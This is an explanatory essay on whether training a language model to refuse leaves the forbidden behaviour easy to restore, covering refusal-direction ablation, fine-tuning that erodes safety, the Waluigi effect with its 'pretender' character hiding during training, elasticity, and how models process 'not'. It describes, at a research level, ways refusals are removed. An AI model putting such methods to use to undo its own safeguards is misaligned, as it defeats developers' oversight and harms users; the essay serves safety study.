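# Whether training an AI not to do something leaves the behaviour easy to restore

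## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The companies that build these models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. This training mostly works, but it is easily undone. Lee, Lee and colleagues note in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) that a few dozen harmful examples can remove a model's refusals.

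The fragility claim is that a small amount of further training restores a prohibited behaviour, for whatever reason. The single-negation claim is stronger because it gives one possible explanation. It holds that the model keeps the behaviour intact and stores a single "not" alongside it, so anyone who reverses the "not" gets the behaviour back. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* discusses a looser, related claim, that training a model to have some property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. Evidence for the fragility claim is not automatically evidence for the single-negation claim, and explaining why requires some terms.

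### Pretraining, fine-tuning and refusal training

Developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it computes) until it is good at predicting the next word. Because the web contains extortion letters as well as tax advice, the model becomes able to write both.

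Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) use the word only for training that also takes smaller steps, often ten to a thousand times smaller than the pretraining average. These smaller steps are partly why people suspect that fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged.

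Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the form OpenAI traditionally used for ChatGPT, in which the model learned either to comply fully or to refuse outright. OpenAI gives the awkward example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, which could be for a July 4th display or a bomb. With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so the model can answer in part.

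The single-negation claim suits the older method better, because one "not" could implement a yes-or-no boundary. It is less obvious what one would reverse in a model that has learned to point to the safety codes and withhold the wiring figures.

### Three kinds of "don't"

People can use a prompt, training text, or refusal training to tell a model not to do something, but evidence about one of these methods does not apply to the others.

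A "do not" in a prompt, the text a model receives when it is used, does not change the model's weights. The model has to process the negation each time, and models are bad at this. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their correct answer to the version without "not" in 37 to 71% of cases. Some models do seem to contain something like a literal "not". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) identifies single internal features that switch a sentence between negated and affirmative, in two of the models more than 90% of the time across four languages. But these features concern negation in text that the model is processing, so they are not evidence about how a model stores a refusal it learned in training.

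Training a model on text that says "do not" changes its weights, though perhaps not as the writer of the warning hoped. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a small model on insecure code under labels such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a model that saw such code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning. It had learned to continue a certain kind of document and had not been taught to refuse anything.

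A trained refusal should appear without an instruction in the prompt, so a test for one should leave such instructions out. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model half of whose training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, accuracy on those questions dropped to zero, so the model's refusals had depended on the instruction.

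### What fine-tuning might do to a behaviour

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to avoid something that it can do. Jain and colleagues set out three possibilities:

1. The model learns a minimal transformation of the old capability, for instance a negation of it.
2. The model loses the capability altogether.
3. The model amplifies the use of some other relevant capability.

If a model that tells crude jokes is fine-tuned until it stops, its outputs don't show which of three changes made it stop. The model may still compose the joke internally and then suppress it. It may no longer be able to compose one. Or the mechanism for composing jokes may be intact, but a tendency to deflect politely, which the model already had, now always overrides it.

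Models that behave the same can differ internally, so Jain and colleagues define a capability by what can be read from inside the model. A model has a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, whatever the model outputs. If f is the old capability, fine-tuning may produce g(f(x)), where g is a small learned change that they call a wrapper. For example, one of their toy models can count the letter *a* in a string, and they fine-tune it to count the letter *b* on strings that always contain exactly one more *b* than *a*. The easy solution is to keep counting *a* and then apply a wrapper that adds one.

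Negation is only one kind of wrapper, so the experiments in which Jain and colleagues found wrappers in small models do not yet favour the single-negation claim over the alternatives. Amplification is even less like negation. If training suppressed the jokes only by strengthening polite deflection, a little training that weakens the deflection will bring the jokes back without reversing any negation.

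### Removing a direction and reversing it

"Negation" must be defined before anyone can look for it in a model. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer and word position it holds a long list of numbers, called the activation, and each successive layer adds to it. A common hypothesis is that models represent many concepts as directions, which are fixed patterns that can be present in an activation to varying degrees.

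To find such a pattern for refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones. They repeated this across layers and positions, and kept the difference that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other change in behaviour. They report that one such refusal direction was enough to do both in each of 13 open chat models. However, they chose the direction from many candidates for its effect, and a difference between harmful and harmless requests may reflect what the requests are about as well as any prohibition.

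Write h for an activation and r for a direction of length one. The product h·r (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) measures how much of r is in h. With h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), it is 3. Several edits then differ only in how many times they subtract or add that component:

| Edit | Formula | Result for (3, 4) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Partial removal | h − 0.5(h·r)r | (1.5, 4) | 4.3 |
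| Removal | h − (h·r)r | (0, 4) | 4 |
| Reversal | h − 2(h·r)r | (−3, 4) | 5 |
| Amplification | h + (h·r)r | (6, 4) | 7.2 |

Reversing a direction twice restores the original vector, (3, 4), just as applying "not" twice restores a statement in logic. Removing the direction turns both (3, 4) and (−7, 4) into (0, 4), so the original vector can't be recovered from the result. If a prohibition were a reversed direction, a second reversal would restore the behaviour exactly. If removing a direction lifts a prohibition, that shows only that the prohibition depended on the direction. Arditi and colleagues removed and added a direction but did not reverse it, so their result bears on whether a single direction controls refusal. This is a looser reading of the single-negation claim than the word "negation" suggests.

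Reversing a concept's direction can suppress the concept, but the reversed direction does not reliably mean the opposite. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), flipping the signs of a concept's pattern lowered the logits (the raw scores from which a model picks its next word) of the concept's own words by 5 to 24, while flipping another concept's pattern had no more effect than a random flip. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), reversing a feature ordinarily read as "lessons learned" changed the reading to "lesson plan".

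Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, built an editing method on the reversal formula because it preserves the length of an activation. They reflected activations associated with untruthful answers, then rotated each one to a learned angle. This raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 29.6% to 51.8%. With reflection alone, accuracy was 30.1%, so reflecting an untruthful activation is apparently not enough to make it truthful.

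### Fragile without a single negation

The fragility of a suppression can be measured without taking a view on how the model stores the behaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) defines durability by how much the behaviour re-emerges after further training, either on data that originally induced it or on reasoning data meant to build capability.

A suppressed behaviour can be easy to restore for reasons unrelated to the suppression being a prohibition. One possible reason is the quantity of data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that models under further fine-tuning tend to keep what they learned from larger datasets and lose what they learned from smaller ones, a property it calls elasticity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the argument as pretraining having a stronger pull than alignment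 because it uses vastly more data. If that is right, a prohibition is fragile because the model learned it from much less data than the rest of its training, and it could be just as fragile even if it were spread across the whole model.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one of the two claims holds without the other. The experiment reversed the usual setup by suppressing refusal. The researchers edited the weights of five chat models to remove the refusal direction, fully in three and partly in two, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 0.90 to 0.06. Because they made the edit themselves, they knew where the suppression was. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal, and the refusal rate rose to 0.61.

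The fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, so it restored refusal by some route other than undoing the suppression. In a separate run, which used different data and trained against a reward model's scores, refusal stayed at 0.07. A suppression that consists of one known component can therefore hold or fail depending on what the later training optimizes for, and when it fails, the component may be almost unchanged. Because this suppression was edited in by hand rather than learned, the result shows that one of the two claims can be true without the other, but not how often that happens.

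### What the single-negation claim predicts

If a trained prohibition is the intact behaviour plus one reversible negation, five things should follow:

1. One component of the model carries the prohibition.
2. Changing that component alone restores the behaviour.
3. Small amounts of further training act mainly on that component.
4. Undoing one prohibition loosens others.
5. Relearning the behaviour is much faster than learning it for the first time.

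The central claim is that one component carries the prohibition, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes in its title. The paper computes a refusal direction for each of several sets of requests and compares what the directions are made of.

Changing the component can restore the behaviour to varying degrees, and the effect needs to be compared with that of an arbitrary change of the same size. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports such a comparison for a different behaviour, a tendency of responses to "derail". Adding a direction was sufficient to produce derailing. To test whether the direction was also necessary, the researchers removed it at all 80 layers. Derailing fell from 21 of 50 cases to 9 in one half of the test and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction left 19 and 23. The direction clearly contributed to derailing,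 but if it had been the only cause, removing it would have reduced the counts to about zero.

To test the prediction about further training, we can use a measure from Glass and colleagues, the share of the original component that fine-tuning restores. It runs from 0 for none to 1 for all, and their own edit scored 0.004. A single negation that training reverses should score high on a measure of this kind.

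The prediction that undoing one prohibition loosens others needs the extra assumption that the prohibitions share a single "not". A model could instead have a separate "not" for each topic. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) concerns pairs of behaviours where fine-tuning a model to show one also brings out the other, which nobody had targeted. A shared prohibition is only one possible cause of such spillover.

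Fast relearning is the most intuitive of the five. Testing it requires a control model that never learned the behaviour, because some behaviours are quick to learn from scratch. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), a study of robot control, argues that if an edit had really erased a skill, restoring it should be no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. The robot skill came back far faster than such a model could learn it. Jain and colleagues make the same comparison for language models using reverse fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning a model back towards what earlier fine-tuning had suppressed. A fast return is good evidence that the capability was not deleted, but it does not show whether the cause was a negation, some other wrapper or an amplified competitor, since all three would leave the capability in place.

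## Arguments that a trained prohibition is easy to reverse

Two arguments imply, for quite different reasons, that a trained prohibition will be easy to reverse. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), an online forum essay, starts from how little separates a character from its opposite, which makes it a natural argument for the single-negation claim. If the elasticity argument in *Language Models Resist Alignment* is right, any fine-tuning on a small dataset is fragile, whether or not it prohibits anything.

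### The Waluigi effect

The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi. Nardo's argument that training for a desirable property P makes its opposite easier to bring out runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model holds a weighted mixture of characters who might be producing the text. Prompts and training change the weights.
2. In the text that models learn from, properties tend to occur near their opposites. Stories pair heroes with villains, and a forum that bans a topic is probably one where people keep raising it.
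3. A character takes a lot of information to specify, but its opposite takes hardly any more, because one only has to change the sign.
4. Training that picks out the desired character has therefore done most of the work of picking out its opposite.

Nardo measures the information needed to specify a character X in bits, as S(X) = −log₂ P(X), where P(X) is the character's share of the mixture. A character with a share of one in a million takes about 20 bits. If changing the sign takes one bit, that character's evil twin (the waluigi) takes about 21 bits to specify from scratch, but only one once the good twin (the luigi) has been specified. S(waluigi | luigi) is therefore much smaller than S(waluigi).

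It is plausible that once a character has been specified, its opposite takes little extra description, but this is true of any two characters with most of their description in common. A tax adviser who plays golf also takes little extra description once a tax adviser has been specified. The Waluigi effect also requires that training for a property P raises the opposite character's share of the probability, or at least does not lower it.

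The essay's main example suggests why training might fail to make a pretender less likely. Bob says he hates croissants, but he may secretly love them and be telling a dangerous crowd what it wants to hear. A sincere Bob and a pretender would say the same things, so we can't tell from the words which one we have. However, this holds only if the pretender almost never slips. If he would give himself away in 5% of replies, a hundred replies without a slip multiply his odds by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The argument therefore needs a pretender who hides very well during training and still reveals himself readily afterwards.

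The third premise also assumes that a character has a single opposite. A Christian preacher's opposite could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist, and a chatbot that answers every question with the same word has no obvious opposite. Refusal does have a fairly clear opposite, compliance. But a model could comply before anyone trained it to refuse, so refusal training can't be what made compliance easy to specify. Easily undone refusals are therefore weak evidence for the Waluigi effect. Better evidence would be a model that is easier to lead into the forbidden behaviour after refusal training than before.

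### Short descriptions, small changes and few examples

Even if describing the opposite behaviour takes only one more bit, producing it could take a large change to the weights or many training examples. "Reverse the sign of every weight" is a short instruction that changes the whole model, while a list of random adjustments to a thousand weights is a long description of a small change. Similarly, a model would probably need a great many examples to learn "refuse if the request has a prime number of letters", though the rule is short.

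*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, and estimates how much access to a trained model shortens that program. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt a pretrained model to perform well, but reaching the strongest performance from pretraining alone often took megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning, less than a kilobyte was enough.

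So training can greatly shorten the program needed to specify a behaviour. But the study measured only behaviours that post-training is meant to encourage, and the Waluigi effect is about their opposites. A short program also doesn't imply a small change in weights. The paper treats small datasets, small weight updates and control through the prompt as different ways of finding a short program, so we can't tell from the length alone which of these would work for a given behaviour.

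### Objections from Nardo's readers

Several readers were unconvinced. One objected that the evidence came mostly from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile to some users in early 2023, and that Microsoft might have fine-tuned it badly. ChatGPT looked like a counterexample, since fine-tuning seemed to have made it harder to manipulate. The same reader suspected that Nardo had confused the effect with growing capability, because a more capable model can follow stranger prompts, including ones designed to get round its training.

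A more sympathetic writer answered that the Bing chatbot's misbehaviour was complex and consistent across conversations, as if the model were competently playing a particular character. This is a fair reason to doubt that the chatbot was malfunctioning at random, but it is weak evidence that training it to be pleasant had created the unpleasant character.

Another objection was that fine-tuning may only select among characters the model already has, without teaching it anything new about them, because pretraining involves far more training steps. One reply was that a friendly model needs to know what unfriendliness is to avoid it. The critic accepted that training might improve a model's understanding of both a trait and its opposite, but saw no reason why this should make the opposite easier to bring out.

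If re-steering is the right description, it hurts the Waluigi effect but helps the fragility claim, because the old behaviour is still intact.

The critic's last point was that reinforcement learning from human feedback never rewards a model for the opposite of P. People compare two replies, one with more P and one with less, and training favours the better one. It is therefore unclear what would make the model more likely to produce the opposite. The critic allowed an exception for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. The critic also proposed that Nardo register predictions in advance and then test a range of base and fine-tuned models blind.

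### A formal version of the effect

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a theorem that they present as a mechanism for the Waluigi effect. They represent a model's probability for an outcome o as a product of the probabilities that several personas give it:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β add up to one. Two personas oppose each other if their log-probabilities have a negative covariance, meaning that outcomes unusually likely under one tend to be unusually unlikely under the other. If developers raise Luigi's weight while the model's overall output stays almost the same, opposing personas must gain weight to cancel the change, and the theorem gives a lower bound on that gain.

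For example, suppose Luigi's log-probabilities have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with Waluigi's, and a third persona is neutral. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.10 and the output may move by only 0.02, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.5 = 0.16, ignoring a small correction term. The neutral persona's weight must then fall by at least 0.26 to offset both increases.

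Other agreeable personas can also cancel some of Luigi's gain by losing weight, which leaves less for Waluigi to cancel and lowers the theorem's bound. Lee and colleagues also state a simpler case, in which one persona, Waluigi, opposes Luigi and none of the others loses weight. But the weights must add up to one, so in that case any gain for Luigi must come out of Waluigi's share, and Waluigi can't grow.

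The condition that the output hardly changes matters even more. It is partly realistic, because developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour during fine-tuning. But refusal training is supposed to change how the model responds to harmful requests. Where it succeeds, the output changes a lot and the bound can fall to zero. Lee and colleagues also caution that their personas are components of a probability model, which need not correspond to any circuit or character inside a real network. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a trained model contains a Waluigi, or that only a single negation separates it from Luigi.

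A second theorem in the paper, relevant to the missing training signal, is that for a fixed amount of change, and to a first approximation, bringing out the opposing persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) contains a loosely similar result. Models that had seen extra text about misaligned AI during pretraining were less misaligned after post-training than the baseline models. Other ways of adding such text caused lasting increases in misalignment, so exposure to the opposite of P can evidently either reduce misalignment or increase it.

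### The elasticity theorem

*Language Models Resist Alignment*, a paper that appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2025, bases its argument on the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that gives the next word a probability p can encode that word in −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. One can then measure how well a model still compresses its old data after it has trained on something new.

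The theorem involves three datasets: a large one for pretraining (D₁), a small one for alignment (D₂) and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning (D₃). Two ratios describe their sizes:

- k = |D₁| / |D₂|, which is much larger than 1
- l = |D₃| / |D₂|, which is much smaller than 1

With a trillion words of pretraining text, ten million of alignment text and a hundred thousand of later fine-tuning text, k would be 100,000 and l would be 0.01. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the model's normalised compression rates on the pretraining and alignment data, the theorem is

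dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the later data grow, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further, and the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness.

The proof makes some strong assumptions: that text consists of zeros and ones, that the three datasets are statistically independent, and that the probabilities within each follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. The paper names the choice of distribution as its main theoretical limitation. Independence is an especially strange assumption for refusals, because the data used to undo a refusal often contain the same kinds of request as the data used to train it, but with the opposite answers.

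The theorem also treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, so it explains little about the effect of training order. Real developers train in sequence, and alignment training has much of its influence because it comes late.

The direction of the change is also a problem. The paper defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate. A lower compression rate is better, so a rise in the normalised rate should mean that compression is improving, but the paper interprets it as deterioration. The theorem is therefore weak support for the claim that alignment erodes first, and the experiments matter more.

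### Resistance and rebound

The first set of experiments tested what the paper calls resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model and saved it at three successive points. They collected each saved version's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. If models resist fine-tuning, it should be easier to train a later version to answer like an earlier one than the reverse.

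Going back did give a lower training loss, meaning that the model found the target text less surprising, in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets. The size of the gap varied enormously:

| Model and data | Loss going back | Loss going forward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general instructions | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama 2 7B, safety | 0.2730 | 0.2809 |
| Llama 2 13B, safety | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
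| Llama 2 7B, truthfulness | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

A difference of 0.0002 means little by itself. Twenty-seven results that agree are harder to dismiss, though they share models and data, so they are not independent tests. A more serious problem is that the two directions of training use different target texts. If earlier versions of a model write more predictable answers, training on those answers will give a lower loss even if the model has no tendency to return to its earlier behaviour. The largest gap came from general instruction data, so whatever the experiment detected was not specific to prohibitions.

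The second set of experiments tested rebound, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return quickly towards its pretrained behaviour. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and then levelled off.

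The models with more positive training ended up with worse scores than the others, which is surprising. A steeper drop alone would not be, since a model that starts higher has further to fall. According to the paper, these models had moved further from their pretrained behaviour and so were pulled back more strongly. This fits awkwardly with the spring analogy, in which a larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring and should give less under the same force.

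Other results fit the theory better. Rebound was stronger in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining text, as expected if a larger k makes alignment more fragile. A comparison of Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters also found stronger rebound in the larger models. Rebound still appeared when the researchers swapped the order, training models to write negative reviews first and positive ones second, so the effect isn't specific to prohibitions.

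### Later tests of elasticity

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rebound in newer models. They used base models, which had no earlier safety training to confuse the results, and briefly trained them to follow instructions. When they then trained the models to be safe and afterwards trained them on unsafe answers, safety quickly fell back to its starting level. When they trained models to misbehave and then trained them on benign data, the misbehaviour also disappeared within a few steps.

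One detail differs from the earlier work. *Language Models Resist Alignment* reports a faster fall after more safety training, whereas Huang and colleagues saw a rapid return however long the first stage had lasted. They propose that the variety of the safety data matters too. In the simplest version of their theory, in which training on one word affects no other word, the force pushing a model away from acceptable replies is

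−a·A + (1 − a)·U

Here a is the probability of an acceptable reply. A and U measure how concentrated the acceptable and unacceptable replies are, each as a sum of squared probabilities. Suppose a model replies acceptably 90% of the time and its unacceptable replies have ten equally likely openings, so U is 0.1. If its acceptable replies always open with the same word, A is 1 and the force is −0.89. If they also have ten equally likely openings, A is 0.1 and the force is −0.08. A stock apology is therefore easy to dislodge because all the probability of an acceptable reply is on one opening word.

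To test this, the researchers built four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to answers in deliberately varied styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster, even when they started out equally safe. This happened with further training on unsafe data and on ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety. The researchers describe their experiments as checks on the theory's qualitative predictions, because they could not measure the forces directly in models of this size. Still, the result counts against any account in which only the amount of data matters.

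*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can make an aligned model easier to attack, and that the size of the effect depends on which examples are used. The researchers fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples chosen from a set of 15,000. In one condition they chose the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that call for the biggest changes to the model. In another they chose the same number of examples with middling gradients. Attacks on the Qwen model succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 18.4% after fine-tuning on the large-gradient examples, and 5.8% after fine-tuning on the middling ones. The damaging examples were often short-answer tasks, whose terse answers clashed with the aligned model's wordy style.

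The same study gives elasticity some support, since the high-gradient examples moved both models closer to the predictions of their pretrained versions. But the Llama model remained much closer to its aligned version (0.14 on KL divergence, a standard measure of difference) than to its pretrained one (0.51), while the success rate of attacks rose from 3.2% to 15.1%. Its refusals had weakened well before it resembled its pretrained version. The gradients showed a modest tendency to point back towards the pretrained weights in the final layer, with effect sizes of 0.18 to 0.41, and no such tendency in the middle layers.

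If models do fall back on their pretraining, the behaviour they return to depends on the text they were pretrained on. *Alignment Pretraining* compares models that had identical post-training but different pretraining text. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, misalignment was 9% in the model pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI and 34% in the model pretrained on unfiltered text. This shows that the influence of pretraining survives post-training, as elasticity requires. It also means that a model pulled back towards its pretraining will not necessarily behave badly.

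Huang and colleagues also found that models that had learned to be safe and then lost that safety assigned higher probability to the old safety data than the original model did, even when their behaviour matched the original's. A pull towards pretraining does not explain this. In one run, the original model's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) on this data was −1.38, where values closer to zero mean higher probability. The average was −1.15 for models given 128 steps of safety training before losing their safety, and −1.04 for those given 1,024 steps.

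The models behaved as if the safety training had never happened, but they still carried traces of it, and longer safety training left more traces. This is also a problem for the single-negation claim, because if safety training had only added a "not" and the later training had only removed it, the models should have ended up exactly where they started.

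## How language models process the word "not"

Adding the word "not" to a prompt produces a fairly consistent signal inside a language model, but subtracting that signal often fails to restore the original answer. Researchers can test this by running the model on the same question with and without the word and comparing its internal activity, which is much easier than testing a trained prohibition. If a trained prohibition is a behaviour plus one "not", we might expect the word to work similarly, as a single signal that can be subtracted.

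### How often models ignore "not"

*Can Large Language Models Truly Follow your Instructions?*, from 2022, tested models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (weights) on negated instructions, and the larger models did worse. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. They wrote 1,718 two-choice questions such as "Child does not want?", with "love" and "marriage" as the options. To get these right, a model has to be able to answer the ordinary question and also respond to the "not". A model that answers as if the "not" were absent, and gets 90% of the ordinary questions right, will get only 10% of the negated ones right, so learning more facts lowers its score on the negated questions. Once models are large enough to respond to the word, their scores rise with size.

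Among more recent models, larger ones seem to handle negation better. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, Yoon and colleagues found that the rate at which models changed their answer under negation rose from 39.1% with 4 billion parameters to 62.6% with 27 billion, the highest rate among the eight models they tested. The lowest was 28.9%, for Llama 3.1 8B. The commercial models did no better than the best open one, with 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.

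In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim criticise earlier work for not separating cases where a model misunderstands negation from cases where it doesn't know the facts. Ignorance can't explain the failures here, because the rates cover only questions the model had answered correctly without the "not". But the questions are odd, and a helpful model might take the "not" for a mistake.

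When models did change their answers, 87 to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind. Asked what is not the capital of Spain, for example, they nearly always named another city, although anything other than Madrid would be correct. Models also tended to repeat the same answers across negated questions. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country will be wrong if it does so for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the one they usually gave to negated questions. This pattern would not be expected if models simply treated the "not" as a mistake in the question.

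### Following "not" through a model

Attention heads and neurons both matter to how a language model processes "not". An attention head copies information from earlier words to the current one, drawing more on some words than others. A neuron works on one word position at a time, and its output can make particular next words more or less likely.

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of "not" mainly in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They transplanted parts of the computation between a run with "not" and a run without it, and measured how far this moved the model's preference between its two answers. In layers 8 to 11, the effect passes mainly to the words that specify what kind of answer the question wants, such as "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, those words and others pass it on to the final position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Swapping the direct path from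 "not" to the final position moved the preference only 1.3% of the way back to its value without negation, compared with 21.9% for the path from words like "the capital of".

At the final position, "not" shifted the activation in a similar direction for each question. The shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean shift, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Roughly 73% of the squared length of a shift with that similarity lies along the common direction, and the rest depends on the question.

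Yoon and colleagues call this mean shift the negation signal. To remove it, they subtracted it from the activation at the final position. Unlike removing a direction, this loses no information, so if "not" did nothing except add that shift, subtracting it would restore the original answer every time. At the best layer, it did so in 48.6% of cases. The results at one fixed layer per model varied widely:

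| Model | Original answer, no edit | Original answer, signal subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |

The subtraction didn't work in Llama. The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the main problem, although the layers in the table are not the best for every model. In a follow-up on factual questions, the researchers edited earlier layers of Llama and Qwen and repeated the subtraction at every word the models generated. The original answer returned in only 21.3% of cases for Llama and 11.1% for Qwen, compared with 56.6% for the larger Gemma.

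This does not rule out a single signal in earlier layers. By the middle layers, "not" has already changed the activations at other words, and the edit does not alter those activations. A signal that began in one place may have spread too far for one subtraction to undo.

### What the signal changes

Once the negation signal reaches the final position, three things change in the later layers:

1. Heads that normally retrieve the original answer draw less on "Spain", so the model retrieves "Madrid" more weakly.
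2. Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
3. Certain neurons promote particular cities, such as Paris.

Yoon and colleagues checked whether the signal works through these components by subtracting it from the larger Gemma and then resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values under negation. The original answer came back in 17.4% of cases, down from 56.6% with the subtraction alone. Most of the signal's effect therefore seems to pass through a small part of the model, but that part varies with the kind of question. For a given kind, the 256 most important neurons overlapped by only 21.5% on average with the 256 most important overall.

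The model retrieves Madrid less and promotes Paris more, and the neurons tend to promote the same answers even when the answer to be excluded is different. This doesn't look much like changing a sign. Yoon and colleagues contrast the model's process with accounts of human negation, in which people use the original answer to work out what to exclude.

When a model wrongly repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. In one attention head, the share of attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model gave a suitable alternative, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself. Artificially strengthening the changes stopped the repetition in about 42% of those cases.

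Models also repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it. In a direct test, however, the heads that retrieve that answer gave it no more support in failed cases than in successful ones, so the test did not support the idea that retrieval was too strong to overcome.

The researchers' remedy is to fine-tune the model to exaggerate its own response to "not". If L₀ is a word's score without negation and L₁ its score with it, the training target is

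L₀ + β(L₁ − L₀), with β at least 1

Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 on the ordinary question, and they score 8 and 7 on the negated one. The "not" cuts Madrid's lead from 4 points to 1, but Madrid still wins. Each unit of β moves the gap by 3 points in Paris's favour, so setting β to 8/3 puts Paris ahead by 4, Madrid's original margin. The correction is larger when the original answer is more confident.

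The researchers trained the larger Gemma on one of their six benchmarks. Its rate of changing its answer rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on that benchmark and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five, with almost no loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers produced similar rates, but the model learned to repeat the same few answers. On the training benchmark, the most common answer in each category made up about 92% of its replies, compared with 13% under the new method. It seems that the model's own response to "not" is usually in the right direction but too small.

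### Suppressing Y or constructing "not Y"

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, compared two hypotheses about how models process prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes animals in general, then suppresses amphibians such as frogs and newts. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes animals such as dogs and horses.

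The difference between suppression and construction matters for the single-negation claim. If the model suppresses the original answer, that answer is still there, and lifting the suppression should uncover it. If the model instead constructs something new to replace "amphibian plus not", the later layers may hold no separate "not" to reverse.

Zhou and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B represent negation in two ways. In the early layers, "not" looks like a single signal. By layer 4, a simple classifier using one direction could distinguish "Y" from "not Y" almost perfectly. Around layer 14, attention heads carry a result to the end of the prompt, and by then it often looks like a new concept. For example, the heads promote "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

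To count such cases, the researchers took the ten words that attention promoted most at each of nine layers and used another language model to check whether any of them related to "not Y". At least one did in more than 80% of examples. A similar search among the words that attention pushed down found something related to Y in more than 30%. The test for construction is lenient, since any one of 90 words in an example can count as a match. Suppression may also be harder to recognise, because when the researchers broke later layers into smaller features, the words that a feature pushed down were mostly uninterpretable. The figures are decent evidence that construction happens often, but they don't measure how much each process contributes to the answer.

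### Sensitive to "not" and still wrong

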